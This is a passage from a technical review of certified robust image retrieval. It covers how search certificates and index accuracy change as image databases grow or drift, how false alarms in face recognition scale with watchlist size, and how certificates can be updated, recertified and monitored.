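
Tests at a single level of change can also mislead. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage at one level can disappear when the change becomes only slightly stronger, even for large pre-trained models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows similar reversals. As photographs gradually turned into paintings, a vision transformer (ViT) first outperformed the other classifiers, then fell behind them. Failures increased gradually with more snow, while most failures in the cartoon style occurred around the same level. If retrieval behaves like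 this, testing on a slightly unusual product line would do little to predict performance on a very unusual one. But these benchmarks have no candidate database, so they can't show whether new images outrank the right match.

### Certified retrieval under a measured gap

Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of certified retrieval under a measured domain gap, though they may have missed one. The closest work is the caption search by Xia and colleagues, but they did not measure the gap between ImageNet and COCO. Sun, Kim and colleagues tested their perceptual hashes on common image transformations, but only empirically.

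Recent theory also leaves the question open. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves a guarantee for a whole set of queries and stored items at once. Suppose every right pair has a similarity at least m above a threshold, and every wrong pair has one at least m below it. If the encoders never stretch distances by more than a factor L, changing a query by less than m/L cannot move any pair across the threshold. The guarantee depends on the worst pair, so a single badly placed ring could reduce m for the entire catalogue. The guarantee also weakens as L grows, and Kumar and colleagues note that L becomes extremely large for deep networks.

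A direct test could use existing photographs, because Milbich and colleagues published their splits and existing certificates already work on the same three datasets. But it would need far more queries than earlier tests. Kakizaki and colleagues certified 40% of bird queries for the top 50, and reliably detecting a fall to 34% would take about 1,000 queries on each of two splits. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, processing a million noisy copies of each query would take one graphics card about six weeks. Only 3% of queries had a certificate for first place, so a gap could greatly reduce the margins there with little effect on certified recall.

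## What happens in large collections that grow

Several groups have measured how search accuracy changes as large collections in use grow or their content shifts. Accuracy here means how often a search finds the nearest images or the right person. None of the groups tested a certified system, so their results are only indirect evidence about certificates. In most of the studies, the kind of image also changed along with the number, so it is hard to say how much harm growth does by itself.

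### Two years of advertisements and seven years of photographs

In *DEDRIFT*, Baranchuk, Douze and colleagues (2023) measured content drift in two dated collections. One holds embeddings of 86 million video advertisements of up to 30 seconds from a large social media site, dated from October 2020 to October 2022. The other holds 84 million images from the photo site Flickr, dated from January 2007 to December 2013. Each collection had a single encoder throughout, so any change in the embeddings came from the content.

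To compare two months, the researchers drew 100,000 embeddings from each. For each embedding from month A, they found the 100 nearest embeddings in month B and averaged their distances. The similarity of A to B is the average of these values over all of month A, with its sign reversed. Equal sample sizes matter because a month with more images offers nearer neighbours even without drift. The similarity of A to B can differ from that of B to A. If B contains everything in A plus a new fashion, all of A's images have close neighbours in B, but images of the new fashion have none in A.

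The advertisements changed steadily without a recognisable pattern. The Flickr images drifted over the years and also followed the seasons, with snow, autumn leaves, yachts and Halloween costumes returning each year.

Baranchuk and colleagues then took queries from one month and checked which earlier months each query's ten nearest neighbours came from. They looked back 12 months for the advertisements and 36 for Flickr. Recent months supplied more than the equal share expected without drift, and on Flickr so did months from the same season in earlier years.

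The earlier estimate that about 91% of queries keep their nearest wrong image when a database grows by a tenth assumed no drift. In these two collections, new images were overrepresented among the nearest neighbours of new queries, so margins for current searches may shrink faster than the estimate suggests. However, the neighbours were unlabelled, and some may have been correct matches, which would widen a margin.

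### An index built for old content

Baranchuk and colleagues studied the inverted-file index, which they consider better suited to billions of items than a graph index. To build it, a program divides a sample of embeddings into clusters and records each cluster's centre. It then assigns every stored image to the cluster with the nearest centre. A search checks the clusters with centres nearest the query, one after another, until it reaches a fixed limit on distance calculations.

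Drift makes a clustered index less effective because the cluster centres stay where the old content was. If a furniture site built its index when most of its chairs were wooden, and plastic ones later became popular, most new photos might crowd into a few clusters. A search near them would reach its search limit after scanning one or two overfull clusters and miss close neighbours in adjacent ones.

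The index held three months of content at a time. Each month, the next month of content replaced the oldest, and 10,000 queries came from the month after the newest one in the index. The researchers compared an index trained on its current content with one trained on the first three months of the series. The table gives the share of the ten exact nearest neighbours that each index found in the month when the two differed most. The index had 16,384 clusters for the advertisements and 4,096 for Flickr.

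| Distance calculations per query | Advertisements, current → old training | Flickr, current → old training |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.842 → 0.732 | 0.796 → 0.744 |
| 12,000 | 0.914 → 0.845 | 0.892 → 0.858 |
| 30,000 | 0.966 → 0.938 | 0.960 → 0.945 |
| 60,000 | 0.985 → 0.973 | 0.983 → 0.977 |

On the advertisements, the old index missed 1.7 to 1.8 times as many neighbours as the current one at every budget, although the loss looks small at the largest budget. Doubling the budget makes up for this, as the old index did as well with 12,000 calculations as the current one did with 6,000. An operator can therefore compensate for drift by searching longer instead of missing more neighbours.

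These figures are from the worst months, so the typical loss is smaller. The index always held three months of content, so the test measures drift without accumulation. A shop that keeps its old products and adds new ones would have both.

### Keeping the index up to date

Rebuilding the index removes the problem but requires reprocessing every stored embedding. Baranchuk and colleagues propose DeDrift, a method that makes smaller repairs. The Lazy version moves each centre to the average of the embeddings now in its cluster and leaves the embeddings where they are. The Split version breaks up the largest clusters and merges the smallest ones into the result, so the total number of clusters stays the same. A hybrid version does both.

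On Flickr in June 2013, an untouched index was 5.8 percentage points behind a rebuilt one, and DeDrift recovered 5.4 of those points with the smallest budget. On the advertisements, it closed much, but not all, of the gap. Lazy updates took one seventieth as long as a full rebuild on Flickr and less than one hundredth as long on the advertisements.

When many unusual images arrive at once, repairing the index can make it less accurate than leaving it alone. The Flickr data originally included many plain-coloured placeholders for deleted photos, which the researchers had filtered out. When they put the placeholders back, Lazy found 83.2% of the nearest neighbours in the worst month with a budget of 20,000, compared with 91.7% for an index left unrepaired. The hybrid found 93.7%, close to the 94.2% of a full rebuild.

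Large services also compress the embeddings to save memory. In the DeDrift tests, compression trained on old content reduced recall by at most about one percentage point. *Quantization for Vector Search under Streaming Updates* (Aden-Ali, Ferhatosmanoglu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger problem. Old compression performed increasingly worse than a freshly trained version, and the gap grew faster when the queries concerned recent content. The results may differ because the two sets of tests used different kinds of drift. Aden-Ali and colleagues had no dated collection, so they divided standard datasets into clusters and added the clusters gradually, which is probably a harsher change than one month of Flickr photos following another.

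Their own method splits the embeddings repeatedly at the median of one coordinate. Adding one image moves a median by at most one position, so few stored images need new codes. On three streams built from datasets of 100 million embeddings, its recall relative to a full rebuild stayed roughly constant. A version of DeDrift adapted to compression matched it on one stream and did worse on the other two.

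An index with high average recall can also do badly on many searches. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to find 99% of the 100 nearest neighbours on average, but between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still fell below 99%. In one test, they built indexes on half of a collection, then five times added a tenth of the data and deleted the oldest tenth. The share of queries below 99% rose from 13.5% to 22.3% for an inverted-file index and from 11.1% to 16.7% for a common graph index. It rose from 7.9% to 17.5% even for Quake, an index designed for changing data. The collection stayed the same size, so the increases were caused by turnover, not growth.

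There is less evidence on additions alone, and it suggests a milder effect. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (2025) describes a graph index that adjusts how much it searches for each query. When its settings were left unchanged after additions, recall could fall slightly below the target, especially when the new batch was half as large as the original data. After deletions, recall stayed above the target. In *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026), a drift warning went off 28 times when a small index only grew and 37 times when it also lost items.

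New kinds of content are a particular problem for graph indexes. To add an image, the program searches for its neighbours and links it to them. *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates* (2026) reports a drop in recall and attributes it to this step, because searches for unfamiliar embeddings are less accurate and the new images probably get poor links as a result.

### A gap that certificates do not count

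Certificates for image retrieval assume an exact search, which compares the query with every candidate. If a shop instead uses an index that searches only some clusters of the database, an armchair can have a valid certificate for first place and still be missing from the results because the search skipped its cluster.

The index does harm only when it misses the armchair, because missing a wrong product can only move the armchair up the ranking. Suppose the shop can certify 60% of its test queries, and the index misses the right product for 3% of all test queries. Then between 57% and 60% of queries are certified and return the right product. The recall figures above don't give this miss rate, because they average over ten or a hundred neighbours, and a correct first match may be easier to find than the tenth.

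An attack could widen the gap by slightly changing the query, which moves its embedding and can change the order in which the search opens the clusters. The certificate proves that the armchair stays nearer to the query than its competitors, but not that the search still reaches it. Tests on ordinary queries can't rule out this failure either, because an attacker can look for a change that sends the search to the wrong clusters.

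Exact search avoids the problem, but it takes much more computation as the collection grows. The smoothed version of the rank certificate requires the distance from each noisy copy of the query to each candidate. With 100,000 copies, that is 5 billion distances for 50,000 products and a trillion for 10 million.

Loh and Lee's index guarantees that, for each query, the chance of finding less than a required share of the nearest neighbours is at most δ. The index rotates all embeddings at random and stores a one-bit code for each coordinate. A search first computes the exact distances to some nearby embeddings to get a radius within which the true neighbours must lie. It then uses the codes to discard embeddings that almost certainly lie outside this radius, and computes exact distances only for the rest. The chance of wrongly discarding a neighbour depends on the random rotation and not on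 the distribution of the images, so the guarantee still holds after additions and deletions, without retuning.

In tests on fixed data, the guarantee failed 45 times in 4,176,000 trials. A single search took about 2.5 times as long as one using a graph index tuned to an average of 99%.

An operator could add the two error probabilities if queries and updates don't depend on the rotation, which Loh and Lee's proof requires. With 1% for the certificate and 1% for the index, both would then hold with a probability of at least 98%. Loh and Lee note that someone who has seen the rotation or the stored codes can make the search fail every time. An attacker who tries many altered pictures and watches the results also learns something about the rotation, so the sum would not safely cover that case.

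### Adding images that match nothing

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of growth is to keep the queries and their correct matches fixed and add distractors, which are images that match none of the queries. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) provides an example from police face recognition, a test of NEC's software for the UK's National Physical Laboratory. The database held photographs of about 400 volunteers and some 178,000 filler images of other people. The software ranked the right person first for every still photograph in the test.

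Accuracy would also have been 100% on any smaller database drawn from this one, because an image that ranks first among 178,400 also ranks first in any subset that includes it. But 400 people are too few to reveal a failure that affects, say, one person in 500. Rank also doesn't measure the margin, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show how many of these searches could get a certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face search. NIST (2019) warned that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one. A ranking test counts these searches as successes, although they are the most likely to fail when new images are added to the database.

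The largest database in the latest round contained 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that reports first place in that test. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes an example from NIST at this scale, given in June 2026. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with earlier and later photos of himself. Several photos, including one with his head turned 90 degrees, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Another returned it in first place with a weak score, and one search did not return it in the first 50 results. Because the example involves only one face, it shows what is possible at that size but not how often it happens.

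NIST (2021) defines the rates of missed and false matches as functions of N, the number of people in the database, but summaries often leave N out. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC's software. Policing Insight reports that the 16 leading algorithms, apparently in the same evaluation, miss fewer than 1% of matches with false positives held at 0.3%. Each figure describes a single setting, so neither shows how much accuracy falls as a database grows.

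### Why false alarms rise at a fixed threshold

Some searches have no correct match in the database, for example when a camera films a passer-by who isn't on a police watchlist. The system should then return nothing. It usually applies a threshold, raising an alarm only if some stored face is similar enough.

Let f be the chance that one comparison with a different person passes the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N of them is

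1 − (1 − f)^N

This is one minus the survival formula for certificates, with f replacing the chance that a new image ends the certificate and N replacing the number of additions. The table gives the result for f = one in a million and the value of f that would keep false alarms at 0.1%.

| Database size N | False alarms at f = 1 in a million | f needed for 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
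| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% | 1 in 12 billion |

As long as false alarms are rare, their rate grows in proportion to the size of the database. The operator can compensate with a stricter threshold, but that also rejects more genuine matches. Growth then leads to more missed people instead of more false alarms, much as it does with result lists of calibrated length.

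### Watchlists of different sizes

Published police tests give false alarm rates for watchlists of different sizes. Mansfield tested live camera searches with NEC's NeoFace software, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeated the test with another product, using the same videos and photographs.

| Software and threshold | Watchlist | False alarms per person seen | Implied f |
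|---|---|---|---|
| NeoFace, 0.60 | 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| NeoFace, 0.60 | 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 60 million |
| Apollo 4, 55 | 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 103 million |
| Apollo 4, 55 | 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 103 million |

The laboratory tested a watchlist of about 180,000 faces and scaled the results down, so the tenfold increase in false alarms for a list ten times as long doesn't confirm the formula, although it matches the formula's prediction for small rates. For Apollo 4, the laboratory states that it assumed false alarms grow in proportion to the length of the list. The Apollo 4 test also assumed that the length of the list hardly affects the rate of correct alerts, which is 89% for both products at both sizes.

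The counts are also small. Against the full list, seven volunteers caused false alarms with NeoFace at this threshold and three with Apollo 4, so the true rates could easily be twice as high. When NeoFace's threshold was raised from 0.60 to 0.62, only one volunteer caused false alarms, and at 0.64 none did.

The laboratory cites police guidance that false alarms should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. At the implied rates, NeoFace would reach that limit with a watchlist of about 60,000 faces and Apollo 4 with about 103,000. These are rough estimates that assume the thresholds stay the same.

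Comparisons between separate tests are weaker evidence about the effect of watchlist size, because the tests also differ in other ways. With watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, an earlier version of NeoFace raised false alarms for about 1 in 1,000 people. The newer version's rate was a sixth of that with a list of 10,000, so better software more than offset the effect of the longer list.

Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports on a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, with watchlists of up to 4,868 people and a threshold of 0.64. The system scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alarms. The trial was too small to test the formula, because we would expect only 0.6 false alarms from that many faces even at the rate Mansfield found for NeoFace's looser threshold of 0.60.

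False matches are unlikely to be independent in any real watchlist. The laboratory's 180,000 filler images show about 116,000 people, because some had been photographed in custody more than once. A passer-by who resembles someone with several photos may match all of them. The false matches are then concentrated in fewer searches than the formula predicts, as with batches of near-identical products. Grother lists twins, siblings and people enrolled under two names as causes of high scores between supposedly different people. Adding a passer-by's twin to the list can cause a false alarm even when adding thousands of unrelated faces would not.

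The value of f also varies between groups. Grother shows results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. When both men came from the same region of the world, the false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550 across regions. The harm from adding a given number of faces can therefore vary widely, depending on whom the new faces resemble.

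Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports an even wider spread for searches of the UK's Police National Database. The false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. By the formula, we would expect a database a hundred times as large to raise the rate by about as much as the difference between white and Asian subjects.

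## Certifying again after images are added

Under the published procedures, each image added to a certified database requires either one run of the encoder or about 100,000, depending on the certificate. Searches found no publication that explains or tests how to update retrieval certificates after images are added, so the updating procedure described here is derived from the published formulas and is untested. The experiments on reusing certificates are indirect evidence because they concern classification, not retrieval.

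### The cost of one more image

For each new product photo, the smoothed method of Kakizaki and colleagues needs one ordinary run of the encoder to certify against query attacks, but 100,000 noisy copies of the photo to certify against candidate attacks. RetrievalGuard covers only query attacks, but it also needs 100,000 noisy copies per photo because it smooths the stored images as well as the query.

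At the speed Wu and colleagues report, one graphics card completes about 560 runs per second. Processing a million new photos would take half an hour at one run each, but 5.7 years at 100,000 runs each. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Nirala, Joshi and colleagues needed 67 seconds per 100,000 copies on a different card. At that speed, the million photos would still take about two years.

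For each new photo, the version with interval bounds needs one run to certify against query attacks and three against candidate attacks. So far, this version works only on very small images.

The extra computation RetrievalGuard needs for each new image looks avoidable. Its proof limits how far an attack can move the query's smoothed embedding, and the triangle inequality then applies to any fixed set of stored points. An operator could therefore smooth only the query and store ordinary embeddings of the products, so adding a photo would take only one run of the model. Kakizaki and colleagues already compare noisy queries with unaltered candidates, and Xia and colleagues smooth the picture but not the captions.

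With 100,000 copies, the deduction for sampling error would also fall from 0.068 to 0.032, because the query's embedding would be the only estimate left. The café search, with its margin of 0.06, would get a small certificate instead of an abstention. But the margins would change too, and nobody has measured by how much. The encoder might place a clean photo of an armchair some distance from the average embedding of its noisy copies.

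### Updating only the affected queries

Suppose the furniture shop has certified 1,000 test queries with smoothing on the query side only. For each query, it stores the average embedding of the noisy copies and the distances to the nearest right and nearest wrong product. When a new photo arrives, a program can update the certificates in four steps:

1. Run the encoder once on the new photo.
2. Calculate the distance from its embedding to each of the 1,000 stored averages.
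3. Compare each distance with the stored one for the nearest wrong product, or for the nearest right product if the new photo is a right match.
4. Where the new photo is nearer, replace the stored distance and recalculate the margin and the certified radius.

The other certificates carry over exactly, because the margin depends only on those two distances. Encoding 5,000 new products takes about nine seconds at the speed above, while certifying all 1,000 queries again with fresh noise would take 50 hours. Somebody still has to label which new products are right matches for which queries, because the program needs those labels.

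Few comparisons change a query's nearest wrong image. If new wrong images come from the same source as the old ones, the j-th wrong image has a 1 in j chance of becoming the nearest to a given query. Growth from 50,000 to 55,000 products then requires about 95 recalculations across the 1,000 queries, out of five million comparisons. If the shop grew to a billion products, each query's nearest wrong image would change about ten times on average. Content drift would raise these numbers for recent queries, whose neighbours tend to be recent too.

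A rank certificate needs slightly more bookkeeping. For each query and size of change, the program can store the distance below which a new image can push the target down a place. For the armchair and changes of size 0.01, this distance was about 0.426. Each new image closer than that uses up one spare place. The program also has to track the target's actual and best possible ranks, because the certificate limits how far the target can rise as well as fall.

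The larger problem is storage. The smoothed distance to a new product photo is an average over all the noisy copies of the query, so the program has to keep 100,000 embeddings per query. With 128 numbers each, these take up 51 megabytes per query, or 51 gigabytes for 1,000 queries. Each new photo then requires 100 million distance calculations across those 1,000 queries.

Squaring the distances would remove this burden. For embeddings of length 1, a quarter of the squared distance also lies between 0 and 1, so the proof by Kakizaki and colleagues still applies. Averaging it over the noisy copies requires only their average embedding, which takes up half a kilobyte. Each new photo would then need 1,000 distance calculations instead of 100 million. The search would also have to rank by the averaged squared distance, which could change the order of some results.

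Caption searches are easy to update in the same way. Xia and colleagues' certificate uses sampling only on the picture, so a new caption requires running the text encoder once and doing a short calculation for each stored picture.

### An error budget for open-ended growth

The published formula for the rank certificate divides the error probability β equally among a fixed number of candidates, which leaves none of β for images added later. An operator could set a maximum database size in advance, such as a billion images, and divide β by that number.

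Another option needs no maximum. It gives the j-th image an error probability of 6β/(π²j²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these shares sum to β however many images arrive. The error term for the j-th image becomes

t = √(ln(π²j²/(3β))/(2N))

where N is the number of noisy copies. The table compares the options for N = 100,000 and β = 1%.

| Number of images | New certificate for exactly this many | Maximum of a billion set in advance | Open-ended budget, latest image |
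|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0114 | 0.0099 |
| 50,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0114 | 0.0117 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0098 | 0.0114 | 0.0129 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.0154 |

With smoothed distances of 0.40 and 0.46, the armchair would keep its certificate for first place against changes of size 0.01 even with the largest of these errors. The 1% applies to each query separately, so among 1,000 certified queries, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average.

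The budget works only if the additions don't depend on the noise samples already drawn. Suppose the shop photographs each new chair ten times, tests all ten photos against the stored copies and adds the one that invalidates the fewest certificates. This favours photos whose distances happen to be overestimated on those noise samples. The shop can correct for this by giving all ten photos a number in the budget, including the nine it rejects. That isn't enough if somebody keeps adjusting a photo based on the test results, because each version then depends on the noise. The shop would then need fresh noise samples to certify the affected queries again.

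Bounding the error of the query's average embedding avoids both the budget and the condition. Wu and colleagues prove such a bound, and it does not depend on the candidates. If the estimated average lies within 0.016 of the true one, its distance to any stored image is off by at most 0.016, no matter who chose the image or when it was added. The error in a quarter of the squared distance is at most 0.008, below the 0.0090 for a new certificate with 50,000 candidates. An operator who ranks by squared distances could therefore let the database grow without limit and without weakening the statistical guarantee.

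Live searches still need fresh noise. An attacker who knew the noise could look for an altered picture whose estimated average is far from the true one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the condition for classifiers that the system draws new noise for every query and the attacker doesn't know that noise when choosing the change.

### Published methods for reusing certificates

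The work of Nirala and colleagues is the closest published counterpart to adding candidates. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short texts, such as "a picture of a ship". Rewording the texts changes the classifier but not the embeddings of the noisy pictures, so the researchers store 100,000 noisy embeddings per picture and recount the votes for each new wording. This gives exactly the same certificates as starting from scratch and cuts the time from 67 to 1.44 seconds. Most of the 1.44 seconds is spent reading the stored embeddings from disk. With the largest encoder they tested, recounting was about 1,000 times faster.

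They reworded the texts for a fixed set of classes and didn't add any, but the stored embeddings would also work for new classes. Their certified radii apply to pictures after CLIP has rescaled their size and brightness. They found that CLIP's certified robustness is quite limited when measured on the original pictures.

Storage is again the main drawback, at 205 megabytes per picture. Nirala and colleagues reduced this to 8.4 megabytes by replacing the stored embeddings with a normal distribution fitted to them. This made the method about 137 times faster than starting from scratch, but some of the radii were too large. Lowering the leading class's estimated share of votes by 1% fixed this in nearly all their tests, but the fix has no proof, so the results are no longer certificates.

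They also tried borrowing certificates from similar wordings, but even wordings whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.98 often gave the leading class very different shares of the votes. In a search, by contrast, if a new photo's embedding lies within 0.01 of an old one's, their distances to any query differ by at most 0.01.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) deals with a change to the network itself. Operators often compress a network before use, by storing its weights with less precision or removing the smallest ones. The method runs the compressed network on some of the same noisy copies and bounds the share ζ on which the two networks disagree. If the original network gave the leading class a share p of the votes, the compressed one gives it at least p − ζ, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01,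 the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61. The method saves computation because a share near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half.

For 500 small CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the certification time for a network with 8-bit weights from 2.91 to 0.71 hours. On ImageNet images, it was only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. For an ImageNet network with a fifth of its weights removed, it was usually slower than certifying from scratch, because the two networks disagreed more often. It also gives smaller radii than a full certification if the operator can process more than about 70% of the original number of copies.

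A similar argument should work for a compressed image encoder, though Ugare and colleagues don't make it. The shop would run the compressed encoder once on each product and estimate how far the compression moves the query's average embedding. If the average moves by at most 0.005, the margin measured from the old average falls by at most 0.01. If compression barely changes the embeddings, most certificates would then still hold, with slightly smaller radii.

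### Cheaper certificates since 2025

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed for a certificate by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. Their system approves or rejects a classifier's answer after a single noisy run. They set the approval threshold on sample images so that, on average, the system approves an answer changed by an attack for at most a stated share of inputs. On ImageNet, with a limit of 5% and changes of size 0.14, the system approved 56% of images, while standard smoothing certified 70%. The system used 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, 50 of them to choose the answer.

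The 5% is a share of all inputs. If only 56% are approved, up to 9% of the approved answers could be wrong in this way. The guarantee also requires that future images, before any attack, come from the same source as the sample. A search result also depends on the database, so the shop would have to set a new threshold each time it adds images.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 3 measured as the sum of all pixel changes, it reports a certified accuracy of 81%, compared with 29% for an earlier method using the same type of noise. Better estimates alone are unlikely to explain this gap. Before using the method for retrieval, an operator would need to know how errors in the approximation affect the radii.

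### Keeping or replacing the encoder

If the shop keeps its encoder, it can update its certificates with little computation, but margins in a crowded part of the catalogue stay small. Retraining on pictures of rings could separate the rings better, but it would void all the stored certificates and could shrink some armchair margins. Fine-tuning to the current candidates has the same drawback.

Recertifying is practical if only the queries need noisy copies. Recertifying 1,000 test queries takes 100 million runs, or 50 hours at the speed above, plus about 90 seconds to embed the shop's 50,000 products again. RetrievalGuard smooths the products too, so recertifying with it would take more than three months. The choice of certificate therefore largely determines how often a shop can replace its encoder.

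*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) describes a possible exception to the rule that retraining voids every certificate. It calculates a region around a model's current weights within which a stated property, such as performance on an earlier task, provably holds, so any retraining that keeps the weights inside that region preserves the property. The paper doesn't show this for retrieval, where the property would have to include the ranking of a particular database. The calculation also propagates ranges of values through the network, and such range calculations were too loose for image retrieval on larger photographs.

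Sun and colleagues improve matching without retraining by imperceptibly altering each image as it enters their reference database. Copies of the image then match more reliably, which increases the certified radius. A shop could do the same with new product photos, but in a ranked search, an altered photo might also move up in searches for other products. A seller who altered a photo to cause this would be carrying out a candidate attack.

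### Why an adapter does not preserve certificates

Separately trained encoders place the same image at unrelated points, so a query embedded by a new encoder can't normally be used to search the old encoder's embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) translates each new query embedding into the old encoder's space, then uses the result to search the old embeddings. The translator, or adapter, can be a rotation or a small neural network, and is trained on 20,000 stored items embedded by both encoders.

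In tests on a million items, the adapters recovered roughly 95–99% of the new encoder's recall in text searches. For an upgrade between two CLIP image encoders, a rotation recovered 94.2% and the small network 97.8%. Training an adapter took about half a GPU-hour, while embedding and indexing everything again would take an estimated 100 GPU-hours. When the old and new models differed much more, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%.

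These are averages over unattacked queries, so they don't limit the error for any particular search. Suppose the adapter places the café query 0.05 away from where the old encoder would have. The distances to the armchair and the lookalike can each change by up to 0.05, so the old margin of 0.06 could become anything from −0.04 to 0.16. The right armchair may still come first and count towards recall even if it has hardly any margin left. In one text dataset, the failures mostly involved rare names and items on the border between topics, where margins are probably already small.

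The old certificates also depended on how the old encoder responds to noise, and the new encoder may respond differently. The shop could get new certificates by treating the new encoder and the adapter as one network and smoothing its output, rescaled to length 1. This would take 100,000 runs per query and none for the stored products. But the adapter would save only the 90 seconds needed to embed the products again, and certifying the test queries would still take 50 hours.

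Later tests are less favourable to adapters even for ordinary accuracy. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter is useful only if it does better than keeping the old model. In one of the paper's text searches, the upgrade raised recall among the first ten results from 0.83 to 0.88, so an adapter had to recover 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old one. A rotation reached 46.8%, and the best of five types of adapter reached 64%. An adapter beat the old model only for an upgrade between two closely related models, and by too little to count as an improvement.

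Vejendla counts how many of the new model's own nearest neighbours the adapter finds, while Zhao and colleagues count documents that people judged relevant. Vejendla also reports 63.5% for the CLIP upgrade with no adapter. That figure is surprisingly high for separately trained encoders, so the strong results may partly reflect how the test was set up.

### Replacing embeddings gradually

Zhao and colleagues stress that an adapter only postpones the work, because the operator can't retire the old embeddings until the new model has processed every item. They also tested a gradual method in which the old model selects, say, 50 candidates for each query. The new model then embeds any it hasn't yet processed and ranks all the candidates. In the same text search, the method came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after embedding 26% of the collection.

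A certificate for such a search would have to show that the right image stays among the 50 nominees under the old encoder, and that it ranks first under the new encoder against every image an attack could bring into the 50. If each part had a 1% error probability, both would hold with a probability of at least 98%. The first part could limit how many queries can be certified. In the tests by Kakizaki and colleagues with 100,000 noisy copies, only 20–25% of queries had a right match certified for the top 50 against changes of size 0.01.

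Other systems search old and new embeddings together during the changeover. *PoTAS* (2026) adjusts similarity scores to make them comparable across the two sets. It also tests an earlier method that translates all the old embeddings into the new space and then replaces them one by one. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes that training a new encoder to be compatible with the old one can compromise its original purpose, and proposes an adapter that leaves the new encoder unchanged.

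Replacing an embedding has the same effect on certificates as removing one and adding another, even if the catalogue stays the same. The updating procedure can handle this if the program also stores the next few nearest products for each query. Otherwise, when the nearest product's embedding moves away from the query, the program has to search the whole database for the new nearest one.

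## Monitoring a deployed system between certifications

An operator who can't recertify after every upload needs a way to tell when to do it. The usual signals are changes in the images, recall on test queries and estimates of the live error rate, but all of these can look normal while certificates are being lost. The published tests described here cover monitoring methods for classification, question answering and uncertified image search, so they are only indirect evidence about certified retrieval.

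### Detecting that the images have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of embeddings could come from the same source. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a similarity score k that falls as two embeddings move apart:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If old and new images are evenly mixed in the embedding space, the three averages cancel out. To check whether a result above zero could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much. DeDrift's monthly comparisons serve a similar purpose but use nearest neighbours.

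Such a test doesn't show whether a difference affects the furniture shop's certificates. If the shop adds 5,000 photos of rings, the test will almost certainly detect them, although they may lie far from every armchair search. If 20 of 5,000 new furniture photos show lookalikes of popular armchairs, the test will probably miss them, although each one could invalidate several certificates. If the shop doubles its stock with more products of the same kind, the test has no difference to detect, but about half of all queries get a nearer wrong image.

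Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show the same weakness in tests that check a stream of data for any departure from a single source. In one simulation, the share of one class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which did the classifier little harm. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which did a lot of harm. The tests behaved much the same in both. They also failed to detect a harmful change that was present from the first observation, because nothing changed after that.

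### Test queries with known answers

Fixed test queries measure recall directly. If the encoder is unchanged and the search is exact, rerunning the same 1,000 queries adds no sampling error, so any fall in Recall@1 comes from changes in the database. But the queries go out of date. Suppose Recall@1 is still 72% on test queries collected in January, but a fifth of customers now search for jewellery, and the right product ranks first in only 40% of their searches. If the other searches still match the January ones, live recall is about 66%.

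The stored images can also serve as queries. *Calibrating Retrieval Geometry* (2026), a paper on recognising places in photographs, searches the database with up to 5,000 of its own images and doesn't let an image return itself. It counts how many different images come back (coverage) and how often separately fitted versions of the system return the same first result (agreement). A system that always returns the same image would score perfectly on agreement, so the method also measures coverage.

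The paper uses these measures to choose settings before any real query arrives, but a shop could repeat the coverage count after each batch of uploads. Coverage would drop sharply if a planted image came first for a large share of queries, though a lookalike of one armchair would hardly affect it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

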